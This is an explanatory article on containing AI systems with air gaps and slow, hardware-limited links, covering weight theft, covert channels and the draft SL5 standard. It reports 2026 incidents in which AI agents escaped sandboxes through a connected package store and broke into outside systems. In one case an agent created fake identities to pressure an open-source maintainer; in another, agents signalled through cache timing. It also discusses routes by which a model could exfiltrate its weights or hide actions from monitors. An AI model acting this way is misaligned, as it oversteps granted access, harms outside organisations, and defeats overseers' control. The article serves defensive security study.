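# Air gaps and low-bandwidth links as a way to contain AI systems

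## Containing an AI system: the risks and the basic terms

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. It differs from alignment, the effort to give a system aims that people would approve of, and it matters most where alignment has failed. The strictest form of containment is an air gap, a physical separation in which a computer system has no network connection to the outside and data crosses only on media that people carry. A low-bandwidth link is a milder form that keeps a connection but makes it so slow that little data can pass over it in a useful time.

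Containing AI systems became a practical problem in 2026. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions related incidents at Anthropic and Google. In October, after a second breakout in September, OpenAI announced that it would train its most capable models without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

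### Bits, bandwidth and latency

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a single choice between two possibilities such as yes and no. Computers commonly store a letter of plain English in eight bits, so a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits. A two-hour film at streaming quality takes very roughly 32 billion bits (four gigabytes), enough for more than a million such pages.

A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits, or about as much as 250 films of four gigabytes each. These are round figures for comparison, and real models vary a good deal in size.

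Bandwidth is the greatest number of bits a link can carry per second. At 1,000 bits per second, far below any modern home connection, a 3-kilobyte page of text takes 24 seconds to send and a 4-gigabyte film takes about a year.

Latency is the delay between sending something and its arrival, and it is independent of bandwidth. A van full of hard disks has far more bandwidth than a slow telephone line, but its data takes hours to arrive, while the telephone line delivers almost at once. The delay matters most when each step depends on the reply to the step before. Someone breaking into a distant computer, for example, reads the result of each command before choosing the next. A thousand such exchanges take under two minutes if each round trip lasts a tenth of a second, but nearly three years if each has to wait for a daily courier.

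Low bandwidth does not by itself prevent this kind of live two-way contact. A fifty-character command is 400 bits, so the link that needs a year to send the film can send the command in less than half a second.

### Four risks

People who propose isolating an AI system may be worried about quite different risks, and a slow or missing network link reduces some of those risks far more than others.

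| What containment is meant to prevent | Bits that have to cross | Live two-way contact |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the weights | Very many | Not needed for the transfer |
| The model copies itself out | Very many | Not needed for the transfer, but probably needed to find a computer to run on |
| An agent acts on outside computers | Few | Usually needed |
| Answers the system is allowed to give do harm | Few, sometimes one | Not needed |

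The threat of theft by outsiders has shaped the most detailed plans. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for laboratories that expect attack by the most capable states. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Such an operation can bribe or place insiders, tamper with suppliers and enter buildings. Some defences will probably not hold against it, so Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap on the traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, which would keep the weights in even if other defences fail.

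A cap on output rate helps prevent theft of a model's weights because the weights file is large. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024), operators can set the rate low enough that copying the weights is still possible, such as for regular backups, but takes so long that staff can detect an unauthorised copy and stop it. A thief needs only a steady outward flow of data, with no replies. A network limit also does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

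A thief can reduce the number of bits to move by compressing the weights or by using the model's ordinary interface. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compression as a serious aid to thieves, and studies defenses that include making weights harder to compress and limiting uploads to what legitimate users need. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can, over time, extract approximate weights or information about the model's architecture just by sending queries. An attacker may also train a new model on the old one's answers (distillation), though the DeepMind researchers think refusals to answer dangerous questions might keep the most dangerous abilities out of the copy.

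Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a model's weights from theft, along with research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. A training method that took years to find might fit in a few pages, and a bandwidth cap set to protect the weights would let it through in minutes.

A model copying itself out has to move the same file, so the same cap applies. Thiergart and colleagues describe a model that tries this as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states, and their present draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. A state that steals a model already has computers to run it on, but a model that sends out its own weights has to find a machine with suitable chips, and probably an account and a way to pay for it. Unless a person helps, all of that takes live contact with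 the outside.

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by running programs and using other tools, typically has its weights on one set of machines and runs its commands on another, inside a sandbox, which is a restricted environment enforced by software on shared machines. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues deliberately keeps this separation and puts experiments conducted by AI models outside the enclaves that hold the weights. An agent that escapes its sandbox may therefore still face a second barrier before it can reach the weights. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, credits Pan and colleagues (2024) with showing that current systems can already copy themselves. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but carrying out the steps of copying is a different task from moving a terabyte across a deliberately narrowed boundary.

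Self-replicating prompt injections, which are pieces of text that cause a model to act on them and pass them to other models, can also spread. Green notes that OpenAI's alignment researchers have published evidence that models will pass on such text, though Green knew of no case outside the laboratory. A page of text would be enough, because it relies on models already running elsewhere and doesn't need to carry weights. A bandwidth cap that stops weights would therefore not stop it.

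Most of the 2026 incidents fall in the third row of the table, an agent acting on outside computers. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one hacking exercise 122 times. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Such code and messages are small, on the order of pages of text, but the agent also needed to receive replies, because pressing a maintainer means reading objections and answering them.

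Some outside actions need less back and forth. OpenAI describes a model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark it was working on asked for results as a proposed code change on the public site GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. OpenAI gives this as an example of the model's tendency to keep trying when it met the limits of its sandbox, including by looking for ways to act outside it. The model posted one proposed code change to GitHub, which takes few bits to send and needs no reply to have its effect.

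The fourth risk is harm through the answers the system is allowed to give. An AI system is useless if nobody can question it, so any workable scheme lets some output reach a person, and that output may be dangerous. It might be a recipe for a pathogen, a program with a hidden flaw that staff install, or an argument that persuades an operator to loosen the restrictions. Even a one-bit answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe", can do harm if it is wrong and people rely on it. Delaying the output does little to help, because its content stays the same. An air gap and a slow link reduce this risk less than the other three, and only by limiting how many answers people read.

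### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were asking how to keep a program from leaking data long before there were AI systems that needed containing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on their own confidential data. He asked how the customer can be sure that the service does not pass the data to the program's owner.

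Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, separated this from another way the service could harm the customer, by doing its job badly. He saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program, but bad work at least leaves wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Leaks correspond fairly well to the first two risks above, and bad work to harmful answers, except that a harmful answer from an AI system may not look wrong to the person who gets it.

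He required the method to stop any confined program from leaking, including one written to defeat it, but accepted that some programs might not work under confinement.

"A Note on the Confinement Problem" lists seven ways a service can leak a customer's data to the service's owner. The first four are obvious: the service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, make a temporary file that the owner checks before it disappears, or send the owner a message. The fifth is the bill. The owner has to see what the customer owes, so the service can encode information in the amount. The customer can reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits by restricting the form of the bill, but eliminating it is much harder.

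The sixth route relies on a rule in some systems that one program cannot write to a file while another has it open for reading. A service that may only read files can open a file to signal "one" and close it to signal "zero". An accomplice program detects the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson used three files for this. The first holds the bit. The service opens the second to announce that the bit is ready, and the accomplice reads the bit and opens the third to acknowledge it. The service then closes the second file, the accomplice closes the third, and the next bit can follow. This method can send a message of any length without changing the contents of the files.

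In the last route, a service sends data without a file by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use. Another program on the same machine can detect the effect on the machine's performance. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but as Lampson pointed out, information theory provides encodings that get a message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

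He sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places that one program can write to and another can read, and he counted the trick with the files among them. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, a term that comes from this note, are things never meant to carry information, such as the load on the system. People later used the term more loosely for any path that carries information although nobody designed or permitted it to.

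None of the seven routes involves a network. On the shared computers Lampson had in mind, the owner's programs could be running beside the confined one, so cutting a cable to the outside would not have blocked any of them. He asked about every channel because a program denied one route can use another. He acknowledged that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list held only those he had been able to think of.

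Today the confined program may itself help search for ways to communicate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that in tests OpenAI asked its own agents to run, the agents found a way to communicate by altering data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. This method is closely related to Lampson's signal through system load.

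Lampson's rules for confinement also fit AI agents surprisingly well. His first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, but agents often keep something. Takashita counted six channels through which one coding agent carried on after a reset of its context (the text the model works from). The network was not one of them, so cutting that agent off from the internet would have closed none of the six. The finding comes from a single-author preprint about one set-up.

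The simplest rule sufficient to confine a program is total isolation, which bars it from calling any other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical, since even reading from a disk involves a call to the supervisor, the part of the system that runs everything else. He replaced it with a rule he named transitivity, which says that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined as well. OpenAI's test environment in 2026 broke this rule. The agents had no internet access, but they could call an internal store of software packages that had it, and OpenAI found that they had made the store send requests on their behalf.

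Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, meaning that the customer decides in advance what goes into them. A purchase order does this for the bill. To mask the load on the machine, the supervisor might have to slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity. He warned that masking could require a lot of resources, and suggested a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit the capacity of the covert channels. The protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, eight trillion bits of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, and an eight-character password about a minute.

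## What counts as an air gap

A computer system is air-gapped if it has no network connection, direct or indirect, to anything outside it. If a computer can reach a second computer that can reach the internet, there is no air gap, even if nobody gave the first computer internet access. Whether a system is air-gapped also depends on which machines are defined as part of it.

Many people use the term more loosely. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a post from before the 2026 incidents, calls "airgap" an underspecified term that plays down the compromises needed when a service depends on being connected. OpenAI preferred what it called flexible network isolation, in which AI systems can work offline, separated from untrusted networks, including the internet. The objection is fair for a public chatbot, which nobody could use across an air gap. It is weaker for training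 a model or using it inside a company, which are the activities that the air-gapped network in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues supports. They expect laboratories close to automating AI research to get more value from using their models in-house than from selling access to them.

### Weaker kinds of isolation

Several common arrangements fall short of an air gap. They differ in which connections remain and in what has to fail before data gets out.

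| Arrangement | Connection that remains | What has to fail before data gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: software restricts a program on a shared machine | The shared machine's own network connection | The restricting software, through a flaw or a wrong setting |
| List of permitted destinations: a program may contact certain services and nothing else | Links to the listed services | Any one listed service that has a route to the outside |
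| Offline environment: a model sees stored copies of web pages and tools | Links used by staff and supporting services | Any one of those links, or the service behind it |
| One-way link into the system: hardware lets data pass inwards only | The inward link | Something other than the link, which cannot carry data out |
| Air gap | None | A person carries data out, or somebody makes a connection |

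Engineers often combine these measures, for instance by running an agent in a sandbox inside an offline environment and giving it access only to a list of permitted services. The layers add protection only if an intruder has to get through each of them and no single flaw opens several at once. None of them is designed to stop programs from signalling to each other through shared processor hardware.

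The uses of a one-way link depend on its direction. An inward link can carry training data to an isolated cluster of computers without giving a model any way to send its weights back over the link. An outward link can carry logs and measurements to staff monitoring a training run from elsewhere, and it stops outsiders from sending commands in. It doesn't prevent the theft of weights, because they can be sent out without any reply. Checking a user's identity normally takes traffic in both directions, so a one-way link is unsuitable for that.

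A system with a one-way link is not strictly air-gapped, because it is still connected to a network. However, a link that only carries data inward can be stricter than an air gap in one respect, since a disk that someone takes into an air-gapped room can come back out with data on it.

### A permitted service with its own internet connection

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a package store, the only service they were permitted to contact. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, counts four other services that the agents broke into, which OpenAI had not named. The agents' sandbox was not air-gapped, because it was connected to the package store, which was connected to the internet.

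GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) traces the weakness to how engineers usually draw up lists of permitted destinations. They consider what data could leave through each destination but forget to check what that destination can itself reach. A program that takes over a listed service gains access to everything that service can contact. GitLab sells software-development tools and has a commercial interest here, but its argument holds for anyone who runs code behind such a list, including companies that build and test their software automatically.

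Finding this weakness in advance requires tracing the connections between a system's parts. Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application and compared two ways of finding them. The existing test, which searched for forbidden strings of text, caught two. A check that started from a declared map of permitted connections and followed every call from one part to the next caught all eight. Takashita both planted the holes and built the check, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the check would find holes made by others. Still, a map of OpenAI's test environment would have shown a path from the sandbox through the package store to the internet, whether or not anyone knew of a flaw in the store.

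OpenAI's response was less demanding than an air gap. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its network controls so that taking over only one workload or supporting service does not give access to the internet. An agent would now need at least two failures. The second barrier adds more protection the more it differs from the first. The July agents worked as a group and shared what they found, so a similar group could search for both weaknesses at the same time.

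### Accidental internet access in test environments

In a separate case, the isolation was missing from the start. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website during hacking exercises run by Irregular, a security-testing company. The models could reach the site because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Irregular had told them they had no internet access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain. OpenAI found no sophisticated escape and no previously unknown software flaw.

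Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs' models in the same environment. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Wrongly believing a system is isolated can be worse than knowing it is connected. A model that has been told everything within reach is simulated has little reason to hold back, and OpenAI thinks its model mistook the real website for part of the exercise. Staff who believe a system is closed may also watch its traffic less closely. Trying to load a public web page from inside the environment before each test would probably have exposed Irregular's error. It would not have revealed the July route through the package store, which opened only after the agents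 had taken over the store.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in the hacking exercise that produced the unsanctioned actions described earlier, so that they could fetch their own tools as a human attacker would. The boundary consisted of instructions about which networks were in scope. The institute never told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing cause of the unsanctioned actions. Instructions are the weakest kind of boundary, because a model can cross them without breaking any technical control. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

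### Training without live internet

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes the "offline world" in which it now trains its most capable models. The models search and browse saved web pages, and according to Engadget, their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments don't connect to anything live. They can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most testing.

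The offline environment was already in place before OpenAI's second breakout. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model found a way out of it on 20 September. The model used a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses to send at least 20 questions to a public chatbot. One question was about the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

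OpenAI's monitoring noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating soon afterwards. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. That delay matters little for the theft of weights over a slow link, but it is ample time to send a page of text. OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models, blocked the route in two independent layers, and said it would not resume training the model involved. It restarted the rest of its frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 1 October.

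OpenAI's offline environment is not an air gap. Diario TI reports that the company acknowledges the system is not fully separate from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires some connections. Business Standard lists metrics, logging and authentication among the reasons for keeping them. Remote work is a further obstacle. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's point that a real air gap would require research teams to work at the data centres.

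OpenAI tested the remaining connections by having its strongest hacking models attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave them code, configuration details and goals such as reaching an outside server or passing information between environments that should have been separate. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as finding weaknesses in almost every service it had kept connected, each of which gave the agents limited forms of internet access. OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat sounds more reassuring, saying that the agents found no route they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

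The two accounts are compatible if routes to the internet existed but using them was likely to set off an alarm. In that case, safety depended partly on detecting an escape and stopping it in time. On 20 September, the escape was detected but not stopped in time. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses and tightened network restrictions, and the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today.

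Outside checks of these claims are limited. Diario TI, citing Reuters, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its active safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

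The stored web pages have to come from the live web. If the service that gives them to the models can also fetch new ones on request, it has the same weakness as the package store in July. A collection that staff fill separately and then disconnect is much safer. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, advise developers to attack every service a model could touch during training, including the internet cache.

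By 18 November OpenAI had not reopened access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes and virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) surrounded by network perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". That wording is stronger than October's, but a perimeter can still let selected traffic through, so the connections for logging and authentication may remain. The post also states that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's design goal, a boundary that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". That goal is demanding, but it concerns how well the barrier performs and allows connections that an air gap would rule out.

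On 9 October, Anthropic announced a policy that covers only tests, whereas OpenAI's also covers training. It did so after finding that Claude models had bypassed safeguards and acted without authorisation on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged these incidents far less severe than those it had reported in July and September. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline.

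Anthropic also built tools that detect and block unsafe web use. In a test, the tools stopped all the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle new ones.

### One network across several sites

Governments run classified networks that span many sites, and whether such a network is air-gapped depends on where one draws its boundary. The draft SL5 standard applies the same idea to AI laboratories. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published the draft in March 2026. It wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt the standard within six months of deciding to. The draft lists security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors, but this does not mean that they endorse the text.

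Under the draft, the protected network has no connection to any external network. It may still cover several sites, including data centres and remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a fault in one device does not expose the traffic. Every site must meet the same physical rules, which include entry through interlocking double doors, alarms, shielding against radio signals and a ban on wireless devices. Machines with direct access to the weights sit in enclaves, each inside a single building. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

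If all the sites count as one system, the network as a whole is air-gapped, but no single site is. The cables between sites run through the outside world, where an eavesdropper may be able to tap them. If both encryption devices fail or somebody steals the keys, data can then escape without anyone carrying it out. An intruder who gets into one remote office is inside the network's boundary, though still outside the enclaves. Each added site gives an attacker another place to try, which is why the draft holds offices to the same rules as data centres.

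Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. If the links cannot, large transfers would have to go on physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they mention that sites could train separately and exchange their updates once a day by courier.

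An air gap also has to let some data in, because AI research needs outside material. The draft requires staff to receive this data in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it there for hostile content, such as training examples that would plant a hidden flaw in a model, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect hostile content designed by a skilled attacker. A harmful file could therefore enter by the approved route even if the air gap were perfect.

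### An air gap as a schedule

Takashita's account of containment models these entries and exits mathematically. It represents computers as points and connections as lines, and divides the points into two groups, which for an air gap are the inside and the outside. The instantaneous cut is the number of lines that cross between the groups at a given moment, which is what an inspector would count on a visit. The temporal cut is the number of different lines that cross at any time during a given period. A defender who does not know when each line will be live has to permanently block every line counted in the temporal cut to keep the groups apart.

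If a network's connections never change, an inspector can see at any moment all the connections that containment must deal with. In other networks, A connections cross the boundary all the time, and another R cross it only during one step of a schedule that repeats every T steps. An inspector who arrives at a random moment will usually see only the first A, but containment must deal with all A + R. Takashita defines an air gap as a schedule in which A is zero. R then consists of transfers on carried media, and the system is exposed only during those transfers.

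If staff carry one disk across during one hour each week, R is 1 and T is 168 hours. An inspector who arrives at a random hour will see nothing crossing 99.4 per cent of the time. Someone who watches for a full day, starting at a random hour, and blocks whatever they see crossing has a one in seven chance of catching the transfer. A defender who knows the schedule can examine the disk during that one hour and do nothing for the rest of the week, but will miss the disk if their clock is an hour wrong.

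An insider is harder to deal with because they can choose when to cross. Watching the boundary for only part of the week gives no protection if the insider crosses after the monitoring ends. The remaining options are to guard the boundary continuously or to find and close every possible route in advance. In Takashita's terms, the known breach of an air gap was a crossing at the one moment a snapshot of the system would miss.

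An offline environment with permanent connections for logging and authentication has an A greater than zero. Takashita considers a few visible connections more misleading than none, because an inspector who sees two is likely to trust the count, while one who sees none may doubt the instrument. In one simulated network, an inspector would have seen 2 crossing connections when containment required blocking 8,194. As Takashita notes, the model counts connections regardless of their capacity, so a floppy disk and a lorry full of hard drives each count as one crossing.

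## The proposal: links that are slow by construction

An AI laboratory that isolates its most capable models still needs to send them questions and read their answers. A low-bandwidth link can carry both while keeping in anything as large as a model's weights, but how well it does so depends on what makes it slow.

### Built-in and enforced limits

A built-in limit on bandwidth comes from the link's hardware, so no software can raise it. An enforced limit is one that software applies to a link capable of more. The table gives rough speeds for three slow ways of moving data and one fast one, assuming each runs continuously.

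| Link | Bits per second | One page of text | Eight trillion bits of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person retyping text at 40 words a minute | 32 | 12.5 minutes | 7,900 years |
| A printer producing 20 pages of text a minute | 8,000 | 3 seconds | 32 years |
| A slow serial line, which sends one bit after another | 9,600 | 2.5 seconds | 26 years |
| A fast optical fibre | 10 billion | A few millionths of a second | 13 minutes |

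Software can limit the optical fibre to 9,600 bits per second, and the fibre would then normally behave just like the serial line. But an attacker who controls that software can remove the limit and copy the weights in 13 minutes instead of 26 years. The attacker could not do this on a line whose components cannot go faster.

An enforced limit is stronger if it runs on a separate device that takes no commands from the isolated machines, because an attacker then has to break into that device too. But it is still a software barrier, and OpenAI's agents got past one in July when they took over the package store.

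Some links look slow only because of a limit that software can change. On most computers, a program sets the speed of the serial port and can raise it from 9,600 bits per second to more than ten times that. The limit is built in only if some component can't go faster, such as a light sensor that responds too slowly to follow faster signals. Printers have a similar weakness. A page of text holds 24,000 bits, but a laser printer with 600 dots to the inch can place about 35 million dots on an A4 sheet. If a scanner outside could read every dot, the printer could move the weights out in eight days. Real scanners would recover fewer dots, so the transfer would take longer. A machine that can only strike letters, such as a typewriter, avoids the problem altogether.

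Thiergart and colleagues call for "hardware-enforced rate limiting" on data leaving the enclaves that hold the weights. That phrase could mean a limit fixed by how the device is built or one that an administrator can change. A network card may discard excess traffic in its own circuits, but if an administrator can change the rate, so can an intruder with the administrator's password. Elsewhere they write of a physical limitation, which suggests a built-in limit, but they do not name a device.

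### A reference design

Several authors have recommended parts of a slow-link system. Together, these parts form one design with an isolated cluster of computers, a one-way link in, a simple gateway, a slow line out, and a person who reads the output.

The cluster holds the weights and runs the model. Its machines connect only to each other and to the two links. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) expected an advanced AI system to need many machines working together, which most software for confining programs does not allow for. They described a cluster within one data centre, with no internet connection, in which a highly privileged program on each machine supervises the untrusted AI program.

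Questions, data and software enter over the one-way link. In an optical version, the outside end has a light source and no sensor, and the inside end has a sensor and no light source, so the cluster can't send anything back over it. This link can be fast. At ten billion bits per second, it would bring in 100 terabytes of training data in about 22 hours. The sender gets no confirmation over this link that a file has arrived, so it has to include extra data for correcting errors, and the cluster can report a missing file only over the slow line.

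One-way links are established equipment. The US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls, on which Thiergart and colleagues base their draft, mentions one-way hardware as an option for controlling information flow. In an interview about OpenAI's July breakout, Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that putting sandboxes behind a hardware data diode, another name for a one-way link, is standard practice in high-security tests. He also thought the agents didn't need the package store, because they could have asked people or other agents outside to fetch software and put it in a folder that was read-only for the agents inside. In the reference design, the agents would send that request as text over the slow line, and the software would arrive over the one-way link.

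Answers leave through the gateway, the device that handles all permitted outgoing traffic. It checks that each message has the right length and uses only permitted characters, and drops any that fail. A device with no operating system and one small task can be simple enough for people to check completely, whereas an ordinary operating system contains millions of lines of code, any of which may hide a flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine.

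The slow line runs from the gateway to a reading station outside. If its speed limit is built into the line itself, it restricts how fast data can leave even if an attacker controls the gateway and every computer in the cluster.

At the reading station, a person reads each message before it goes any further, which limits the flow more than the line does. At 250 words a minute, one reader gets through about 240 pages in an eight-hour day. A line carrying 1,000 bits per second can deliver 3,600 pages a day, enough to keep 15 readers busy. A laboratory with one reader who checks everything therefore needs a line of less than 70 bits per second. The reader may catch a plainly dangerous answer, but is much less likely to catch one written to look harmless.

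### How the proposal developed

The early proposals restricted what a system could say but not the speed of the link. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) addresses a problem raised by the philosopher David Chalmers, how to keep a superintelligent AI system from leaking out of its confinement. According to Babcock and colleagues, one of Yampolskiy's measures limits output to answers to a small number of yes/no questions, which are securely shuffled before anyone sees them. The aim was to prevent the system from manipulating the reader.

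An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so *n* such answers carry at most *n* log₂ *k* bits, however long the system runs. Ten questions with four options each give 20 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of text. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes that his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

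Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, considered what developers would accept in practice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. They sorted containment measures by burden into light, medium and heavy, and gave the multiple-choice limit as an example of one that would severely reduce a system's usefulness. They thought air gaps were also burdensome, and insufficient. Developers also need to protect test logs from tampering, reset the hardware fully after each test and stop simultaneous experiments from communicating, none of which an air gap does.

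Babcock was blunter in *The AGI Containment Problem*, the presentation that accompanied the paper. He expected developers to run all such experiments on networked computers, because they have to get work done. He thought the likely compromise was routers that restrict where messages can come from and go to. OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 was a similar compromise. Turchin (2021) collected the known ideas for confining AI into a single model with several levels of defence, borrowed from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. He treated confinement as an additional measure that might stop some dangerous systems.

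*Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (Greenblatt, 2024) is about stolen weights rather than persuasive answers. Greenblatt notes that weights are far larger than most files people want to protect. If the answers a model produces over its working life add up to roughly as much data as its weights, an operator can cap total uploads and still serve customers. An attacker who controls every server would then be unable to get the whole model out.

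A cap on total uploads is an enforced limit, because something has to count the data and cut the connection. In case the counting fails, the full design in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* adds a built-in limit, using cables that can physically upload only at a low rate. Several independent meters monitor the same optical fibre through splitters, which divert part of its light. Some of the meters could be made with unusual manufacturing processes, so that a flaw planted in common hardware would not affect them, and they could show their readings on an attached display instead of sending them over a network. The building has thick walls and a single entrance, and guards search everyone who leaves.

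Greenblatt said he was not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the idea. He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that it could cheaply force attackers to resort to physical theft, and about 60 per cent that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

The gateway without an operating system comes from the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter suggested using a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, to keep the weights away from the programs that handle requests. Someone defending the post replied that a bandwidth limit is easier to trust because it can run on a simple processor. They also described a cluster whose only contact with the outside would be one very basic machine offering a few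 operations, such as answering a question or adjusting a model. They conceded that this would not stop an attacker who had tampered with the cluster's hardware beforehand and sent it coded messages through the permitted operations.

Other commenters doubted that the weights would stay large compared with the traffic. One imagined a small leak in each of a billion user sessions a month. Greenblatt himself later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers were moving towards smaller models.

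Later work has mostly examined what passes over the link. Rinberg summarises Greenblatt's idea as an argument about a single wire and introduces a paper that builds on it, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The paper estimates how likely it is that each piece of an answer came from the claimed model without tampering, and uses this to bound how much data an attacker could hide in normal traffic. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* also starts from Greenblatt's proposal.

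Thiergart and colleagues give the clearest recent statement of the proposal in the SL5 draft. They describe the physical limit on data leaving each enclave as the "hard cap" behind monitoring and other defences. They say the proposal assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they ask for different controls where this is false. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or having the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave carry out.

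None of these sources contains the full reference design. The SL5 draft comes closest, with an isolated cluster, a cap on outgoing data and screening of material from outside. Its rules for the enclave boundary do not require a gateway that runs without an operating system, or that a person read each answer, and one-way hardware is optional. Greenblatt considers one-way cables, though he did not know how easy they would be to build. He would have another AI model check the outputs and people review what it flags.

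### The argument in four premises

The case for the slow link can be written as four premises:

1. The harm needs many bits to cross.
2. The permitted link is the only way across.
3. Nobody can raise its speed from inside.
4. Useful work fits through it.

The first three guarantee a minimum time for the harm. If the harm needs at least *M* bits, and all of them have to cross a link that carries at most *B* bits per second, it takes at least *M*/*B* seconds. Sending eight trillion bits of weights over a link of 1,000 bits per second would take eight billion seconds, or about 250 years.

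The first premise is reasonable for a large model's weights but false for a malicious program or a misleading answer. The second fails if a machine can signal by radio or someone can walk out with a disk. The fourth isn't needed for the calculation, but it affects whether the third stays true, because if useful work does not fit through the link, the people doing it have a reason to install a faster one.

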